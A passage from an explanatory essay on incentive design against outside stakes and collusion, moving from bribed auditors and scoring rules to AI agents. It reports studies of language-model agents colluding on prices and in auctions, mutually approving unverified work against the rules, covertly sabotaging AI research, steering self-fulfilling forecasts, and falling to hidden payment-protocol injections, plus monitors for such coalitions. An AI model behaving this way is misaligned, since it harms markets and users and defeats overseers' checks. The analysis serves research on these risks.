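More importantly, the regulator has to know how much the bribe is worth. If the hotel would really earn £20 million, an equal split gives each side £10 million, while the £10.1 million prize is worth at most about £5 million on average, whatever the hand. The mechanism makes protection cheaper, but it still needs a limit on the outside stake.

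It also offers less protection than the simple reward if the auditor bets with strangers. An auditor with a hand of 0.1 expects only about £500,000 for reporting the evidence. An auditor with a contract that paid £1 million if the regulator approved the hotel would destroy the evidence whenever her hand was below about 0.2, or one time in five. Under the simple £10.1 million reward, she would have reported it.

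### Collusion-proof contracts

Economists had been studying how to prevent secret agreements for decades. In *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997), participants can communicate and collude, but each has private information, and the resulting mistrust can prevent a deal. The Poker mechanism creates such mistrust artificially, while the earlier theory relies on private information people already have.

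The same two economists developed the theory further in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000), which studies how to pay for a public good when people's values tend to be similar. Suppose a town asks two neighbours what a new road is worth to them. If they can't collude, the town can compare their answers and reward them in a way that makes lying unprofitable. In standard theory, this works even if their values are only slightly similar, but if the neighbours can coordinate their answers, a slight similarity helps the town only a little.

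The 2000 paper proves that the designer loses nothing by considering only contracts that leave the participants no worthwhile side deal, since the official contract can include anything they would have arranged in secret. But the best such contract usually leads to a less efficient decision about the road. This loss of efficiency shrinks towards zero as the neighbours' values approach perfect correlation. In the hotel example, the regulator instead pays for protection with prizes.

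Preventing collusion is still hard when participants can freely exchange money and goods. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) notes that most research on auctions simplifies the problem, for example by limiting the size of the colluding group or by counting a deal as a threat only if it leaves no member worse off. A designer who relies on such a result has to check whether real bidders face the same limits.

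### Which condition each remedy removes

An outside stake can do damage when a participant can influence an event, stands to gain or lose from it, and has more at stake than the incentive margin. A remedy can target any of these three conditions.

| Condition | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Average the settlement price | The price is slightly out of date |
| Influence | Use more advisers, or respond less to each | More people to manage, or a less responsive decision |
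| Influence | Fix prices in advance | About 6 percent of the value or revenue in the painting example |
| Exposure | Ban a contract or limit positions | Less hedging and forecasting, plus the cost of enforcement |
| Exposure | Keep votes secret | Constituents can't see how their representatives voted |
| Exposure | Use the Poker mechanism | Half of the corrupt gain with two players, whenever evidence comes out |
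| Stake larger than the margin | Pay more for accuracy | Grows in proportion to the stake |
| Stake larger than the margin | Require deposits | Ties up money, which may lose its value in an attack |

Disclosure doesn't remove any of these conditions by itself, but it can tell the designer how large the margin needs to be.

Larger payments and deposits work only up to a certain stake, so they suit cases where something else limits what people can bet. Rules against holding outside stakes don't require the designer to know the size of the stake, but somebody has to enforce them on people who may trade under other names. Reducing each person's influence helps whatever the size of the stake, although a large enough stake can make up for the lost influence.

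Reducing the forecasts' influence on a decision can also be much cheaper than paying for accuracy. In the flood example, halving the city's response to the forecasts would reduce overspending as much as raising the experts' budget from $5 million to $20 million. But the city would then spend only $80 million on barriers, instead of $130 million, when a severe flood was certain.

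## Reward design for AI agents

The designers in the last section paid experts and auditors money they could keep. The reward in AI training is only a number. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model never owns the score, and its outputs may not be scored after training ends.

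An incentive guarantee that holds for paid jurors may not hold for a trained model, because nobody can calculate the model's incentive margin from its training reward. A juror who gives up a reward of 10 for a bribe of 11 is comparing two sums of money. A model trained to give accurate verdicts may keep giving them whatever anyone offers. But the same training might instead have produced a model that pursues high scores, or one with some other aim that happened to earn good marks.

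An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending messages or making purchases. It can still have an outside stake in four ways:

- It can earn money or receive payments elsewhere. A purchasing agent with access to a trading account could hold the same kind of contract as Ana.
- It can have aims that reach beyond the task someone is grading. The AI company Anthropic found transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment.
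- Its forecast can change the event it forecasts, and with it the forecast's own score.
- It can be one of several judges that earn rewards for agreeing with each other, which is the kind of reward that a P + epsilon promise exploits.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Under the quadratic rule, Ben's expected penalty had one part for inaccuracy and another for how uncertain the winter was, which his report couldn't change. If people act on a forecast, the forecaster can shrink the second part by choosing a report that makes the event more certain.

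Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work out the consequences. Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a new restaurant will survive its first year, and investors read the forecast. If the system publishes 80 percent, the true chance is 80 percent. Each 10 points it adds to the forecast attracts more investment and raises the true chance by 3 points. With *a* at 100, the expected penalties are:

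| Forecast | True chance once published | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 100% | 86% | 1.96 | 12.04 | 14.00 |

The forecaster therefore scores best by forecasting 100 percent, although the restaurant still has a 14 percent chance of closing. With a weaker restaurant, the rule would push the forecast down instead. If the honest forecast were 20 percent, the forecaster would score best by publishing zero, which would cut the restaurant's true chance of survival to 14 percent. Nobody has bribed the forecaster, and the score doesn't depend on whether the restaurant's survival is good or bad.

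Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point if it is accurate once people have reacted to it. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a forecast short of certainty is almost never both a fixed point and the one with the best expected score. They also limit the damage. For the quadratic rule, the gap between the forecast and the true chance is at most

*influence × distance of the forecast from 50 percent*

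where influence is the largest change in the true chance per point of forecast. Here the limit is 0.3 × 50, or 15 points, and the actual gap is 14. A forecaster with an influence of 0.1 could never be more than 5 points out.

For a yes-or-no question, a designer who knows the maximum influence can find a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as she likes, but the resulting reward is very uneven. In the paper's example, the rule pays millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

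Some questions have several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would come true if published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) gives the example of a newspaper that predicts a bank run, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each come true. A forecaster that picks one of them is in effect choosing whether the bank survives. The paper proposes to remove that choice by having the system return a set of answers instead of a single one.

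Whether a real model would steer events this way depends on its training. A model trained only on past events can't improve its score by changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training methods which treat the true probabilities as fixed while improving the forecast tend to settle on honest forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways that steering could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, companies might keep whichever models score best in use, or a model trained on historical data might behave differently once its forecasts can affect events.

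### Scoring competing forecasters

One remedy is to ask for forecasts that depend on how people respond. If a forecast of many Covid cases leads to social distancing that prevents them, there may be no single forecast that is right, but a forecaster can correctly predict few cases with distancing and many without it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this example, but proves that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts of this kind.

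One solution is to score an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. In the restaurant example, this would mean penalizing only inaccuracy and ignoring uncertainty. This method needs more than one observation, because a single restaurant's survival or closure can't show whether the true chance was 80 or 86 percent.

Hudson instead has forecasters compete. In an example he takes from Othman and Sandholm, project A has a 50 percent chance of success, project B has a 25 percent chance, and a manager will choose the one with the higher forecast. Under the quadratic rule with *a* at $100, a lone forecaster who tells the truth expects a penalty of $25. A forecaster who claims that A's chance is only 20 percent gets B chosen and expects a penalty of $18.75, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

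Suppose instead that two forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's. If both tell this lie, the manager chooses B and each receives zero. If one of them reports 50 percent for A instead, and the manager goes by the most favourable forecast for each project, she chooses A. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is then $25 and the liar's is $34, so the honest one gains $9 on average. Neither forecaster profits from making the result more predictable, because that would improve both scores equally.

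Hudson proves that every equilibrium of this scheme leads to the best choice. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true chances. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, zero-sum training kept models from learning to steer the decision and reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

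Outside stakes bring the problem back. The two scores always add up to zero, so forecasters who lie together lose nothing as a pair. A contractor who wants project B only has to offer each forecaster slightly more than the $9 they could gain by abandoning the lie.

### Agents that promise to pay each other

Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider could promise payments but took no part in the game. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a player who can promise payments and also commit to how they will play. In the paper's example, a leader chooses Top or Bottom, and a follower chooses Left, Middle or Right.

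| Follower's choice | If the leader plays Top | If the leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Leader −1, follower 0 | Leader 2, follower 0 |
| Middle | Leader −1, follower −2 | Leader 0, follower 2 |
| Right | Leader −1, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower 1 |

Without commitments, the leader always does better by playing Bottom, so the follower chooses Middle, and the leader gets nothing while the follower gets 2. Suppose the leader instead commits to playing Top with probability 1/3 and promises to pay the follower 1 if the result is Bottom and Left. The follower's three choices are then each worth 2/3 on average, and a slightly larger payment would make Left the best. The leader would then get about 1/3 on average.

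The leader needs both commitments to get a payoff above zero. The threat of Top makes Middle less attractive to the follower, and the payment makes Left as good as Right. Although the follower is paid, its payoff falls from 2 to 2/3, and the total payoff falls from 2 to 1. An agent's power to make believable promises can therefore harm the agents it pays.

The best commitment is easy to compute when there is one follower, even in large games. If the leader commits to a single action, Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives the necessary payment. With two or more followers who choose simultaneously, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the game grows. This difficulty offers little protection against bribery, since a briber does not have to find the best promise, only a profitable one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that the problem becomes easy again if the leader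 can send each follower a private signal linked to the leader's own action.

### Whether software makes promises cheaper and more credible

Software agents can probably make such promises more cheaply than people can, because drafting a contract, checking its conditions and negotiating over very small sums costs them little. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this well. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played four games in which self-interest leaves everyone worse off, as with Hana and Ivan's road.

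In one version, each agent proposed a contract with payments that depended on the players' actions. The agents voted on the proposals, decided whether to accept the winning contract and then played. Other versions relied on repeated play, reputation or a mediator that could act for the players. The scores below run from 0 percent if nobody cooperates to 100 percent if everybody does.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
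|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7% |
| Reputation, two versions | 23% and 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% |

The gains from contracts varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 percent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while the older GPT-4o averaged 45 percent. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same tools could help agents collude at other people's expense.

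The experiment enforced every contract automatically, so agents could count on each other to pay. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats the lack of credible commitment as the basic obstacle to cooperation between agents and develops contracts that an outside authority could enforce. It also finds that language models bargain poorly when their positions are unequal.

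A promise backed by money locked in a blockchain contract is believable whether a person or a program makes it. Without that money, an agent's promise may be less credible than a person's, because its operator can reset it, replace it or cancel its access to funds. Secure payment systems solve only part of this problem. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digital signatures to authorise purchases. Instructions hidden in the text an agent reads could corrupt its decision while leaving the signed payment technically valid.

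Agents therefore seem to have a cost advantage over people, but a credibility advantage only when something external guarantees payment. None of these experiments compared agents directly with people.

### Experiments on collusion between agents

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have offered language-model agents an outside payment to corrupt an auction, a vote or a forecast. Tewolde and colleagues tested side payments between players, but in games where the payments helped the whole group. The closest test of a corrupt offer is *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), which offered 12 models secret and plainly unfair tools for colluding in two competitive games. Most models accepted, but a tool worked only if both partners took it, so a single model that refused could block most of the alliances that others wanted.

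*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient selling agents, instructed to value future profits, settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level. Replacing one of them with an agent that pursued only immediate profit cut the gap to about 10 percent. The gap was 36 percent with three patient agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Collusion broke down completely when language models faced Q-learning agents, which use a simpler trial-and-error method and couldn't interpret the language models' signals.

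AI agents can reach high prices without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which two sellers could see only each other's past prices and still priced above the competitive level. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages, and that GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sellers who colluded more often made less profit, so the collusion wasn't simply a skilled response to incentives.

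Models also make mistakes when incentives favour honesty. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) had models from four families bid in second-price auctions with no outside stakes. Prompting them to think about their opponents increased their average bidding error by $0.76, and asking them to act as risk-averse bidders increased it by $1.51. Even if a designer calculates the margin correctly, the agents may not respond to it.

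Agents on a team can form a coalition that gains at the others' expense. *Colosseum* (2026) prompted some agents to do this through a private channel. In 40 pairs of runs, a monitor that read the channel and reported collusion to the whole team cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.8 points to 0.4, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1 points. Agents that collude without being told to might hide it better.

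No study appears to have directly tested agents that trade on events they can affect. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) and *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) both put language models in prediction markets, but the models could only bet on outcomes, not affect them. A simple experiment would let agents write a program and trade on whether it passes its tests. The experimenter could increase the size of the bets to see when agents start to plant bugs.

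### Agents that approve each other's work

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI judges. Two agents each checked a piece of code for bugs, then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only after reading the other's complete log. The logs ran to thousands of characters and the agents could send only 200 at a time, so the rules left them no option but to reject. But an agent earned 10 points whenever its verdict matched the true quality of the work, which usually favoured accepting.

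Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where a pair of agents had accepted each other's work twice. He then resumed them under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs, never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
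| Agents told that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point penalty for improper acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ended and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents' record of past rounds kept the behaviour going after the reward ended, and also under the penalty, which cancelled the 10 points for a correct acceptance. If the agents had simply been weighing payoffs, either change should have restored the original behaviour. Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped ended joint acceptance, because the newcomer always refused. The remaining agent still accepted in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts for the three models.

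Joint acceptance often returned if the reward continued. With GPT-6-Luna, it returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with one experienced agent and in 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. Letting the agents send complete logs worked much better than changing the payoffs. When they could do this, they accepted deliberately faulty work in 2 of 135 cases.

These agents had a reasonable excuse, since the message limit meant that nobody could approve good work without breaking the rule. The experiment also used only pairs that had started colluding fairly quickly, which may exaggerate how long the behaviour lasts. The points were messages in the agents' conversation and didn't alter the models' parameters, so the results concern what agents learn while working rather than in training. The reward was for correct verdicts, and nobody seems to have tested AI judges rewarded purely for agreeing,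 or offered such judges a P + epsilon promise.

### Pricing actions or shaping aims

An operator can limit an AI agent's outside stakes more thoroughly than an employer can limit a person's. The operator can cap how much money the agent holds or receives, which provides the bound that many of the guarantees in the last section depend on. It can also record every position in the agent's accounts, whereas a manager like Eva can hedge without telling her shareholders. Neither measure covers an account that the agent's user or a briber holds elsewhere.

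The operator can reward judges for being right instead of for agreeing, as with the voters whose answers an inspector later checked. If checking every verdict is too expensive, the operator could check a random one in twenty and multiply the reward for each correct one by twenty, which would leave the expected reward for honesty unchanged. Rewarding correctness works only for questions that somebody can eventually answer.

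*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes a broader case for this approach. It argues that when monitoring is imperfect, hiding information is rational for an agent that has private information, knows it is being monitored and has a different objective from its principal. Designers should therefore make it worthwhile for agents to reveal what they know. *Making deals with AIs* describes a small attempt to do this, which offered models a share of a $100 prize pool for evidence of their own misalignment. Such an offer competes with whatever the model could gain by hiding the evidence, much as a counter-offer competes with a bribe. It can work only if the model values something that people can give it and believes they will deliver it.

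The main objection is that payments and penalties don't address the most dangerous stakes. A model that wants a certain outcome in the world has a stake in it without needing an account or a counterparty to place a bet. No operator can cap the value of that outcome to the model, and a reward large enough to outweigh one aim may be far too small for another. On this view, developers should concentrate on training models that don't have such aims.

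Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a way to do this for forecasting. They would train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers. If several answers would each come true, separate software would choose between them using rules that people can inspect. The paper's main theorem limits the risk of a dangerous predictor:

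*chance that training produces one ≤ largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error × most that training can multiply that share*

Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that training would not increase it much because training never rewards harmful results. These are arguments about plausibility, and nobody has yet measured the share, or training's effect on it, in a real system. The theorem also covers only a single predictor, not several that interact or an agent built around one.

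Cahyono's results support part of the objection, since penalties did little to change two of the three models once they had learned to accept unverified work. But letting the agents send complete logs worked best among the remedies that left their memories intact. It made the existing rule possible to follow and required no change to the agents' aims.

Giving an agent good aims also doesn't remove the stakes of the people it works for. Suppose Ana's bidding agent aims only to serve her and knows about her $50 contract on the price of the painting. If it expects the rival to bid $150, it will bid $120 for her, just as she would have. Better training could make the agent more faithful to Ana, but the seller would still need protection from her contract.
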